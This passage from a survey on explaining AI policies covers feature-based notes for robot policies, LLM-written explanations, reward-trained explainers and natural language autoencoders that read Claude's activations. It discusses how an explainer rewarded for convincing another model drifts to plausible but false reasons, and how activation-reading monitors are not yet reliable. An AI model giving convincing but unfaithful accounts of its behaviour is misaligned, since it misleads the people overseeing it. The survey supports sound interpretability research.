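
MIND's notes about OpenVLA matched the feature record on 85 to 89% of questions about grasping, holding, placing and motion, but gave the correct failure type in only 15 of 48 cases.

The first figure measures how accurately the notes report the text the language model was given, while the second measures how well they match what went wrong in the simulator. If the text is incomplete, the notes can report it accurately and still miss the cause of the failure.

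The record seems to be the limiting factor. Ahmed and colleagues found that a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16 of the 48 cases, so a better writer would probably not help much. They blame the concept list, which lacks some of the task stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. Accuracy also varied widely across task sets, from 2 of 19 failures to 9 of 14.

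Having many features for one concept can make the record less reliable. Suppose two features fire 100 times each, correctly on the same 90 occasions but wrongly on different ones. Each has a precision of 0.90. If the concept counts as present whenever either fires, it is counted 110 times, 90 of them correctly, and precision drops to 0.82. In Tan and colleagues' bucket game, each feature they selected for a bucket had a precision of at least 0.8, but the features combined in this way had an average precision of only 0.51.

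MIND's monitor for π0.5 in simulation used 4,425 named features for just 31 concepts. On the physical robot, the notes named the right failure in one of eight cases with the full record, and in three of eight when the record included only the best feature for each concept. The change is in the expected direction, but eight cases are too few to show a reliable improvement.

A note can also describe the policy correctly but get the failure wrong. In some attempts on the physical robot, features named for holding a pot lid fired briefly although the hand had never grasped it. The policy may have wrongly represented the lid as held, and a faithful note should then report that error. Or the features may have responded to something else, which would make their name wrong. Comparing the note with the simulator or the record can't show which explanation is correct.

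### General or memorised

Swann and colleagues classified most of the features they found as "memorised", meaning that they belong to a particular scene or recording, rather than "general", meaning that they respond to the same kind of event in many episodes. They labelled 30 features by hand, trained a classifier on four statistics, and applied it to every feature. The classifier labelled 89% of π0.5's features as memorised when the policy had been fine-tuned on DROID, a varied set of real-world recordings, and 97% when it had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, a smaller simulated set. For OpenVLA, only 42 of 9,389 features counted as general.

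If most features are memorised, they are a poor source of explanations, because a reason tied to one kitchen won't help anyone predict what the robot will do in another. Ahmed and colleagues dispute that most features are memorised. They point out that Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the autoencoder, and that nobody tested the hand-written names on further episodes. They argue that reading tokens separately and testing each name yields many general features.

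The classifier does undercount general features, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. For LIBERO, it calculates the probability that a feature is general as

P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 × bursts + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × duration)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, "bursts" is the average number of separate activations in the episodes where the feature appears, and "coverage" is the share of episodes in which it appears. One feature seems to represent the robot's starting position. It appears once per episode in 73% of episodes, in all kinds of scenes, and gets a probability of about 0.27. Even if it appeared in every episode, it would get only 0.37. A feature for grasping lids, which worked for metal, glass, paper and plastic ones, also counted as memorised.

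It is less clear that averaging the tokens is to blame. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the tokens separate, except that they averaged each camera image into one token. They found these features harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of generality. Ahmed and colleagues tested several altered versions of MIND, but none that averaged the tokens, so they haven't shown that averaging makes the difference.

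The results for OpenVLA also conflict less than they seem to. At most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features, or about 0.4%, kept their names at new starting positions. Swann and colleagues found that about 0.4% of their features were general. These shares don't measure the same thing, since a feature can be general without matching any concept on MIND's list. But the number of useless features hardly matters for writing explanations, as long as there are enough good ones to cover the important events.

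MIND's test of generality also has a gap. Swann and colleagues note that two of the LIBERO task sets use a single base scene for all ten tasks. A feature's name can therefore hold on an unseen task from the same set even if the feature works only in that scene.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same statistics but further divides general features into those that react to the current situation and those that predict what comes next. The distinction matters for explanations because "the gripper is closed" describes the scene, while "the gripper is about to close" describes what the policy will do.

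### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Researchers usually judge autoencoders by benchmark scores, and most of the evidence on these scores comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection, and concluded that two of them should not be used at all. In some settings, an autoencoder's scores on both measures got worse the longer it trained.

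The other measures could distinguish very different designs but mostly not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish the variants despite the random differences between training runs, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activation. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

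In the measure closest to naming, one language model labels a feature and another predicts from the label when the feature will fire. Its scores varied by only about 0.5% between runs. But Chanin couldn't check whether they track the autoencoder's quality. That requires artificial data whose true features are known, and his artificial data contained no text to label.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part was left at random values and only the rest was trained. On a test that identifies concepts from five features, the partly random autoencoders scored within 3 to 8% of the fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the features a network uses.

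Comparing named features with random directions, as Ahmed and colleagues did, is a better safeguard than a benchmark score alone. Random directions covered no concepts in OpenVLA, but the contrast was smaller in a third policy, LingBot-VLA. When LingBot-VLA lifted a pot, the autoencoder's features covered 37 to 39 of 74 concepts, compared with 29 for the raw activation values and 14 for random directions.

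Jin and colleagues tested whether the features contain the information a robot needs to do its task by replacing the activation with the autoencoder's rebuilt version as the robot ran. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the rebuilt version captured 99.9% of the variation in the activation, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and these mistakes add up over a run. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time in every layer tested.

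MIND only reads the activation during normal operation, so it can't cause such failures. But a description built from its features could still leave out something small that matters to the policy.

### Teaching a concept without a name

Some features may be useful even though people have no word for them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such features in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025). AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

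The researchers represent a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. For each one, they solve a separate optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it makes the solution use as few of the network's numbers as possible. The constraints make the direction fit something AlphaZero does. For a plan, the constraints use a sequence of positions from its search, whereas a concept such as having an extra piece could be found in a single position.

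This method yields many directions, and two filters select the ones worth teaching. The first keeps concepts that contain information found in the network's activity on AlphaZero's games but not on human games. The second tests whether a concept can be taught to another program that hasn't learned it, and whether it helps that program with a task.

To teach the concepts to people, Schut and colleagues used chess positions that illustrate them. Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the right-hand side with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. All four players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples.

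The study had four players and no control group that practised without the examples, so some of the improvement could come from practice. It is still a useful contrast to MIND because it conveyed something about a policy without naming it. Schut and colleagues note that describing such concepts may require new language, and they relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. Teaching by example may not work for a beginner, or for a warehouse manager who wants a one-sentence answer.

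### What a fixed list leaves out

MIND names a feature by matching it to a concept on a list. If no concept matches, the feature stays unnamed, and MIND leaves it out of both the monitor and the explanation. MIND could not have named AlphaZero's concept this way, because nobody would have put it on the list.

Free-form descriptions avoid this limit. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model reads 15 passages, most of them chosen because the feature is strongest there, and writes a description of the feature. The procedure then scores the description on 14 other passages. Other models learn to translate activations directly into text.

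*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) applied the idea to OpenVLA. A model that can interpret images was given clips in which a feature became much more active, and it described what the robot was doing. A second model used only this description to predict the feature's activity in new clips. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the descriptions averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features.

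Individual descriptions were less reliable. One scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Another scored 0.97 but was hardly specific to its feature, because descriptions of other features scored 0.92 on the same clips. One feature was strongest in runs that nearly always failed. It coincided with a stalled attempt to grasp a coffee pot in one task and with a mug held near an open microwave in another. Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis and the features as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

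A missing concept is most harmful when a similar one is on the list. If the list for the warehouse robot included "ledge wet" but not "lamp lit", the feature that responds to the lamp would be named "ledge wet" with perfect precision. The name would hold on unseen episodes from the same warehouse, and clamping the feature would send the robot into the corridor, as expected from the name. The name would pass every test despite being wrong, and a free description based on the same recordings could easily be wrong in the same way.

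## Turning the findings into sentences

A person or a program still has to put a decision path, a set of values or a list of active features into words. In MIND, a language model writes short notes from a record of named features, so the notes can be no better than the record. Other systems give the writer different amounts or kinds of information.

On a wet morning with the lamp lit, two robots at a warehouse junction both take the corridor, one in response to the lamp and the other in response to the water. Faithful explanations of their choices would differ, but a writer can only produce different explanations if it has different information about each robot.

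### Filling in a template

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills in. If a decision tree tested the ledge, the battery and the corridor before choosing a route, the program might take every condition from the tree and write, "I took the corridor because the ledge was wet, the battery was not low and no pallet was in the way."

Sentences built from a template soon become long. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies two agents that search a grid of 20 rooms after a disaster. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. A follow-up, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), prints the full list of conditions behind one step east by the engineer. Of its 32 lines, 18 only rule out a position (for example, "engineer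 is not in room (3, 3)"), and just two identify a room that contains rubble. The template cannot pick out the lines that a person would find informative.

In exchange, the text is accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the explanations in their user study for made-up statements and found none in the template versions. But a template isn't completely neutral, because its designer chose the fixed words. "Because" presents a test in a surrogate tree as a cause of the agent's action, and the phrase "as high as any other action" in Khan and colleagues' template could hide the difference that decided the choice.

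For the two robots, a template gives different sentences only if the extracted facts differ.

### Borrowing players' reasons

Ehsan and colleagues' translation network for Frogger, by contrast, learned from sentences modelled on players' remarks. For a later version, in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected about 2,000 remarks directly from 60 players:

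1. The game pauses after a move, and the player explains aloud why they made it.
2. Software transcribes the remark, and the player later reviews the moves and corrects the text.
3. A program writes out the board as a string of symbols and pairs it with the move and the remark.

The network has two parts, as in the machine translation systems of the time. An encoder reads the symbols and turns them into lists of numbers. A decoder then writes the sentence one word at a time, giving more weight to the parts of the board that matter for the next word. Training makes the players' actual words as probable as possible:

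maximise Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, s, a)

where s is the board, a is the move and wₜ is word number t of the remark.

Once the network is trained, a separate Q-learning agent plays the game, and the network receives the board and the agent's move. When the frog hops right, a typical explanation is that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog had to go right to avoid them.

The formula doesn't refer to the agent's network or its values. If two agents make the same move on the same board, the sentence-generating network has the same sentences available for both, whatever led each agent to its move. A network of this kind would treat the lamp robot and the water robot alike.

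The reasons can change even when the policy stays the same. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained one version of the explanation network on the whole board and another on the area around the frog. The first tended to give longer reasons that included some strategy, and the second gave short ones about nearby obstacles. The difference came entirely from how much of the board each version received as input.

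"To avoid the cars" is a human Frogger player's reason applied to a Q-learning agent's move. The agent may have moved right for that reason, but the sentence is not evidence that it did.

### Giving a language model the decision path

A large language model has already learned from its training text how people explain things, so nobody needs to collect remarks for each new game. Zhang and colleagues' method combines this fluency with facts about the agent:

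1. A program fits a decision tree to the agent's choices. In the 2025 version, the tree also learns from states that it reaches itself, as in VIPER.
2. For the decision in question, the program follows the tree to the leaf and writes out each test along the way as a line of text.
3. The language model receives a description of the game, a note on what the lines mean, three sample explanations by a human expert, the lines themselves and the agent's action.
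4. It writes an explanation in ordinary prose.

One of the expert's samples explains the 32 lines above. The expert writes that the engineer goes east because room (2, 2) contains rubble, and that it seems to be looking for rubble to remove. This is far easier to read than the list, but it also goes beyond what the list contains. The list includes rubble in two rooms, and the expert picked the nearer one. The expert also inferred that the engineer's purpose is to remove the rubble.

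In the sample for Pac-Man, the character moves south because there is food there and no ghost, "creating a safe path to increase Pacman's score", although none of the listed features concerns the score. The samples therefore show the language model how to add a purpose as well as shorten a list.

The prompt also describes the features as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". That is true of the tree but only assumed of the agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate an explanation only if the tree and the agent choose the same action. The two agreed on 83 to 100% of actions for the search agents, but only 78% for Pac-Man and 75% for an agent that looks for a red ball among other objects. About a quarter of that last agent's decisions would get no explanation, and these may well be the unusual ones that people ask about. Even when the tree and the agent agree, their reasons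 may differ, as in the power grid.

### What the language model does without the path

To measure the effect of the decision path, Zhang and colleagues needed to know the right explanation. They therefore used agents that follow hand-coded rules. A "rescue" agent deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, a "search" agent explores every room first, and a "fixed" agent walks a set route and ignores everything. GPT-4 wrote explanations with the decision path, with sampled moves by the agent in place of the path, or with neither. An expert then checked whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. The first two rows below cover situations where rescue and search agents would make the same move but do different things next:

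| Agent | With the path | With sampled moves | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 described almost every agent as a rescuer. This happened to be right for the first agent and was nearly always wrong for the others. Each figure is based on only about 20 explanations, but a gap between 90% and zero is far too large to be due to chance.

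The path had the advantage of being in plain English, while the sampled moves and the current situation were given as strings of ones and zeros because the full text would have been too long for the models of the time. But GPT-4 could evidently read the strings. When the search agent was one step from its goal, GPT-4 named the goal correctly in 95% of cases with sampled moves, 70% with the path and 90% with neither. The format therefore probably can't explain the failure to recognise the strategy.

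The experts' samples may have helped too, because they included one for each of the three behaviours the language model had to recognise. It could do worse with an agent whose strategy the samples don't cover.

The path also reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. In the first study, Zhang and colleagues counted factual errors and wrong assumptions in 30 explanations for each version, ten for each type of agent. Explanations based on the path had significantly fewer, and rates were again far lower with the path in the 2025 study. Sampled moves sometimes led to more hallucinations than no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because GPT-4 made fewer definite claims when it had less information. A low hallucination rate can therefore mean only that an explanation is vague.

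Even with the path, the details were often wrong. When the search agent was still more than one step from its goal, 90% of the explanations identified its strategy but only 25% named the room it was heading for. The path showed that the agent was checking for unexplored rooms, and GPT-4 then chose a likely one. A reader can't tell from such an explanation that the strategy comes from the tree and the room is a guess.

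The 29 people in the 2025 study didn't reliably notice the errors either. Their odds of flagging an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained a hallucination, but that difference could easily be chance. The standard error is so large that the true ratio could be anywhere from about a quarter to ten, so Zhang and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that people can't detect hallucinations. Still, the study gives no reason to rely on readers to catch mistakes, and preventing them is safer.

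### Would a better language model help?

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones are much better at working out what is happening in a game. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) measures this ability in seven small environments, including a slippery grid and the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. A program called a model checker calculates the exact chance of success for every action in every state. The language model then answers questions such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, or whether every successful run must pass through a particular state.

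A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a one-billion-parameter model did worse than random guessing. The tests are deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, such as two states with almost the same chance of success, so the scores probably understate how well the models would do on typical cases.

Gross and Spieker argue that a language model that fails these tests can't faithfully explain any policy in that environment, because explanations consist of claims about which actions are good or which states are dangerous. Their argument holds for explanations in terms of consequences, but it seems too strong for one like "the tree tested for rubble and found some", which a weak model could report correctly without knowing whether clearing rubble was wise.

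A language model could also pass the tests and still make the error GPT-4 made with the search agent. The test questions are about the best action in the environment, whereas an explanation must describe what a particular agent responds to. Exploring every room first is a poor strategy, so a model that understood the game perfectly might be even more inclined to describe the agent as a rescuer. Similarly, a model that understood the warehouse better would more convincingly attribute the lamp robot's choice to the water.

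Follow-up questions create the same risk. Zhang and colleagues let users ask the language model what would have happened if some feature had been different. If the path is "the ledge is wet, so take the corridor", it doesn't cover a dry ledge. The model then has to answer "What if the ledge had been dry?" from general knowledge, but it does so in the same confident tone. Running the tree or the agent itself on the changed situation would give a better answer.

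### Whole runs and results from several tools

A single decision path is also too narrow to describe an agent's overall behaviour. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir record complete runs of the agent, turn its observations and actions into text, and have the language model summarise them. For the warehouse robot, the summary might be that it usually takes the ledge, switches to the corridor on wet days, and sometimes waits at the junction.

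This means people don't have to choose the predicates or fit a tree, and newer models can process much more than the five sampled moves that fit into GPT-4's prompt in Zhang and colleagues' first study. But the language model has to find the pattern as well as describe it. If wet ledges and detours appear in the same runs, it may connect them as people normally would.

*TalkToAgent* leaves the analysis to conventional tools. One language model reads the user's question and picks a method: an attribution score for "which input mattered?", a breakdown of expected rewards for "what is it trying to achieve?", or a simulation for "why not do this instead?". A second model receives the charts and a description of the system, then writes an answer of up to about 200 tokens. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 picked the right method 97.5% of the time when its prompt included examples and 96.6% without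 them. The smallest model tested scored 85 to 89%.

The agent in these tests controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and must keep two of the tanks at set levels. When asked which variable mattered most at a certain moment, the system answered that the error in tank 2's level had the strongest effect on pump 1, with a score of +5.8. It added that the agent was mainly adjusting pump 1 to correct tank 2. The score supports the first statement, but the second is a reasonable guess at the agent's purpose. The attribution tool measures only how strongly an input pushed the output.

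Another question was why the agent didn't do the opposite for 200 seconds, to stop the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. According to the paper's discussion, the opposite control immediately relieved the problem in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2, whereas the full answer in the supplement states that it made control worse both immediately and in the long run. These two accounts of the same experiment would give a user conflicting impressions of whether the idea would help tank 1 in the short term.

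When a language model writes code for an alternative controller, a second one checks whether the simulated behaviour matches the user's request. There is no similar check on the explanations, which the researchers judged only by reading examples. They report that correcting a mistake in their attribution tool slightly changed the results and the text. The language model had described the faulty numbers as fluently as the correct ones.

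### Rewarding an explainer for helping a reader

Instead of relying on prompts, researchers can train a language model specifically to explain. Yang, Zeng and colleagues do this in *Policy-to-Language* (2025). Their explainer reads a situation and the agent's action and writes an explanation. A second language model reads the situation and the explanation, without being told the action, and estimates the probability of each possible action. The more probable it considers the action the agent actually took, the better the explanation. In its simplest form:

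reward = p(actual action | situation, explanation)

The second model's estimates are noisy, so Yang and colleagues train another network to generate the rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded explanations more likely. This takes much more work than Zhang and colleagues' method, but nobody has to write sample explanations or rate thousands of outputs.

The weak point is that an explanation can earn the reward by giving away the answer. Suppose the lamp robot has taken the corridor, and the second model responds to four possible explanations as follows:

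| Explanation | Probability of "corridor" | True of the lamp robot? |
|---|---|---|
| "It took the corridor because that was best" | 1.00 | yes, but uninformative |
| "It needed the longer, safer way round" | 0.98 | no |
| "The ledge was wet" | 0.95 | no |
| "The lamp was lit" | 0.60 | yes |

The first explanation leaks the action by naming it. A filter could remove the word "corridor", but the second explanation would still reveal the route by describing it. Blocking every such hint is difficult because a good explanation is supposed to make the action easy to infer.

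The third row shows a subtler problem. "The ledge was wet" doesn't leak anything, but it scores well because the second model associates wet ledges with danger, while a lit lamp could mean many things. Training would push the explainer away from the true reason and towards one that the reader already finds convincing. For the CoinRun agent, "it goes right to get the coin" would score almost perfectly on every training level.

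A better reward would test the explanation on other situations. If the lamp is lit over a dry ledge, a reader told about the lamp will correctly predict that the agent takes the corridor, while a reader told about the water will wrongly predict the ledge. The explainer would then have to describe the policy, because repeating the action would no longer help. But someone has to create situations in which the possible reasons lead to different actions, which requires some idea of what those reasons might be.

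### Translating activations into text

The methods covered so far write explanations from the agent's behaviour or from facts that another method has extracted. A natural language autoencoder works directly from the network's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that they represent the activity as a paragraph of text instead of a list of features.

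One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation comes from. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises hundreds of thousands of text snippets. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Without this stage, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
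2. The two then train together on new activations. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The usual score is the share of variation explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the rebuilt versions have an average error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

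As in *Policy-to-Language*, this objective only requires the description to be useful to another network, so the text need not be true or even readable. Penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point helps keep the text in ordinary language.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the description mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to fit "mouse" instead, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activity changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". The intervention is similar to clamping a feature, and its effect is evidence that the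 plan in the description influenced the output. The same description also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, such as "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick".

Descriptions often include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they tend to be right about the theme but wrong about specifics. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention. The researchers recommend looking for themes, and for claims that recur at neighbouring words, because those are more likely to be true.

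An outside test shows that a natural language autoencoder's high reconstruction score is almost no evidence that its descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports training two of these autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries in which Claude had deliberately made false statements. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variation, respectively. But when Claude Opus 4.8 compared their descriptions with the original text, it judged only 7.6% of the first one's claims and 0.7% of the second one's to be true.

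One likely reason is that a small part of the description holds most of the useful information. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that word, it still explained 67% of the variation, so the rest of the description could be nearly all filler.

Training removed some kinds of falsehood. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of the second stage. The sentence was always the same, so it used up space without helping reconstruction. False claims that varied with the text were much harder to remove, perhaps because the reconstructor could learn what each one stood for. In the ordinary autoencoder, the share of true claims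 fell from 21% to 7.6% during the second stage.

Results are better for larger models. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. A claim that is false about the text can still reflect something in the network, as with MIND's notes about the pot lid.

The descriptions have been most useful as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up on weak hints that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers still had to check the data to confirm the cause.

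In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic has increased its work on reading activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs reveal less about how they reached an answer. The team thinks translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this in production. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

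The method doesn't transfer easily to the warehouse robot, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the network under study. That network must therefore already be able to produce text, which a small control network can't do. Robot policies built on a language model, such as OpenVLA, might be suitable, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked only with language models.

### Choosing a writer

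For someone who has to pick a method, the two robots are a useful test:

| Writer | What could make the two explanations differ | What the writer may add |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A difference in the extracted facts | The word "because" |
| Network trained on people's remarks | Nothing, if both robots make the same move | The reasons people usually give |
| Language model with extracted facts | A difference in the facts | A purpose or a specific goal |
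| Explainer rewarded for one decision at a time | Nothing, if both robots make the same move | Whatever convinces the second model |
| Natural language autoencoder | A difference in the networks' activity | Details that fit the theme |

A template is usually enough for engineers looking for a fault, and a long list is worth reading if it lets them know where every statement comes from. A warehouse manager will not read 32 lines, so a language model is useful for shortening them. The main question is how much freedom to give the model. It can be told to leave out purposes and goals unless they appear in the record, and the program can print the facts it used below the text.

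A practitioner can easily check whether the facts affect the explanation by keeping the situation and the action the same, swapping in facts from an agent with a different strategy, and comparing the two explanations. If the text hardly changes, the language model is explaining the situation and not the agent, as GPT-4 did when it called the search agent a rescuer.

The trade-off remains because a more fluent writer has more room to add reasons that the policy never had. Suppose a researcher has correctly found that the robot responds to the lamp. A template will produce "I took the corridor because the lamp was lit". A fluent language model may well add that the lamp warns of a wet ledge and that the robot wanted to avoid a fall, so the manager would see no reason to check the bulb.

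## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the policy

A manager who reads that the robot took the corridor to avoid a wet ledge can't tell whether the robot responded to the water or to the lamp. Researchers can test such an explanation by comparing it with facts they can calculate, using it to predict what the agent will do, or changing something and watching whether the agent reacts as the explanation implies. If the robot responded to the lamp, "the ledge was wet" is a false explanation of its choice, but it still passes some of these tests.

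### Exact answers about the environment

Most explanations contain claims about the environment, such as "the ledge is dangerous" or "the corridor is the better route". If the problem is small enough, the model checker that Gross and Spieker used to grade language models can check whether these claims are true. At the wet junction, the chance of reaching the dock is 1 by the corridor and 0.9 by the ledge, so a language model that names the ledge as the safer route gets no credit.

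The smallest language model scored below random answers only on the deliberately difficult questions, where it averaged 0.43 and random answers averaged 0.51. On randomly chosen questions, it scored 0.55 and random answers scored 0.54. Some parts of the averages also seem to rest on very few cases. In four of the seven environments, every score for judging which of two states is safer is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers, which would be almost impossible with 20 pairs. This question still counts as much as any other in the averages.

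These scores don't show whether an explainer correctly identifies why a particular policy acted. "The ledge was wet, and a wet ledge is riskier" would get a perfect score, while "The lamp was lit" contains nothing the model checker can grade.

Gross and Spieker point out that a model checker can analyse a fixed policy in the same way. For the warehouse, this would require a formal model in which the lamp and the water can vary separately. The checker would then find that the lamp robot crosses a wet ledge whenever the bulb fails, which refutes the claim that it always avoids wet ledges. Unlike a log, the analysis covers situations that have never occurred, but it is practical only when the problem is small enough to write down completely.

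### Policies with known reasons

Another way to check explanations against known answers is to test the explainer on a hand-written policy, as Zhang and colleagues did with their search and rescue agents. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) does this with behaviour trees, which are hand-built hierarchies of checks and actions for controlling robots. The researchers can trace which variable led to a decision, so they know which explanations are correct.

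Researchers gave two language models all the information needed to find the cause of a robot's decision, and counted how often an explanation named a variable that could account for it. They also checked whether the explanation gave the variable's correct value and whether it included variables that did not exist in the robot's model. Even the larger language model found few of the true causes. The researchers attribute this to weak causal reasoning, especially when the cause comes some time before its effect. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

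This is a closer test of faithfulness than the model checker's questions because the answer key contains the policy's actual reasons. A good score wouldn't show that the explainer can explain a neural network, for which nobody can supply a complete list of checks. A bad score is more informative, because an explainer that can't find the cause when given the whole controller is unlikely to find it from a log of a network's behaviour.

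### Explaining or remembering

A language model might also answer correctly because it has read about the environment. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (2026), a workshop paper by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, raises this question about language models' explanations of failures in reinforcement learning. The problem is easy to see in Gross and Spieker's tests, which include the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Any large language model has probably met its solution many times. The results of the two larger models in each environment give some idea of how much this matters:

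| Environment | Reasoning model | Mid-size model | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Measuring water with jugs | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Pickup and delivery | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Stock trading | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Slippery grid | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dam control | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Job scheduling | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The reasoning model did best on the two classic puzzles. Unlike the other five environments, these have no element of chance, so a model can solve them by working through the moves one at a time. That seems a better explanation of the reasoning model's scores than recall, although the table can't rule recall out. The mid-size model's training data presumably covered the puzzles too, yet that model did no better on them than elsewhere.

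A direct test would keep the story of the river-crossing puzzle but change the rules, for example by making the wolf and the cabbage the pair that can't be left alone together. The model checker can calculate the new answers, and a language model that gives the old ones is reproducing them from its training data. To test explanations of an agent's failure, the tester could alter the recorded run so that the agent fails for an unusual reason. If the explanation still gives the usual reason, it came from training data about the game.

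### Predicting the agent

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the agent will do in related situations. The observer may do quite well without any explanation, so researchers measure the improvement. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

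Suppose an observer sees the lamp robot take the corridor on a wet morning with the lamp lit, then has to predict its route in 100 other situations. Without an explanation, she gets 60 right.

| Test situations | Right after "the ledge was wet" | Gain | Right after "the lamp was lit" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and ledge agree in all 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| They disagree in 20 | 80 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 |
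| They disagree in all 100 | 0 | −1.5 | 100 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the false explanation gets a perfect score. The test can expose it only if it includes situations where the two explanations lead to different predictions, so how convincing a good result is depends on which situations are chosen.

An observer may also predict the action correctly because the explanation reveals it. This can happen when researchers reward an explainer for helping a second model guess the action. As a precaution, the explainer in *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) sees the preceding situations, actions and rewards but not the decision it has to explain, so it can't simply restate that decision.

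### Language models explaining themselves

Most recent work on simulatability concerns language models that make a decision and then explain it. Such a model is also a policy, though an unusual one because it can write its own explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that this explanation has no special connection to the decision. Asking for an explanation starts another run of the same network, and the output of the second run need not describe how the first one worked.

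Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to judge cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed from the first in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that gave them. The normalised gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, was between 11% and 36.5%.

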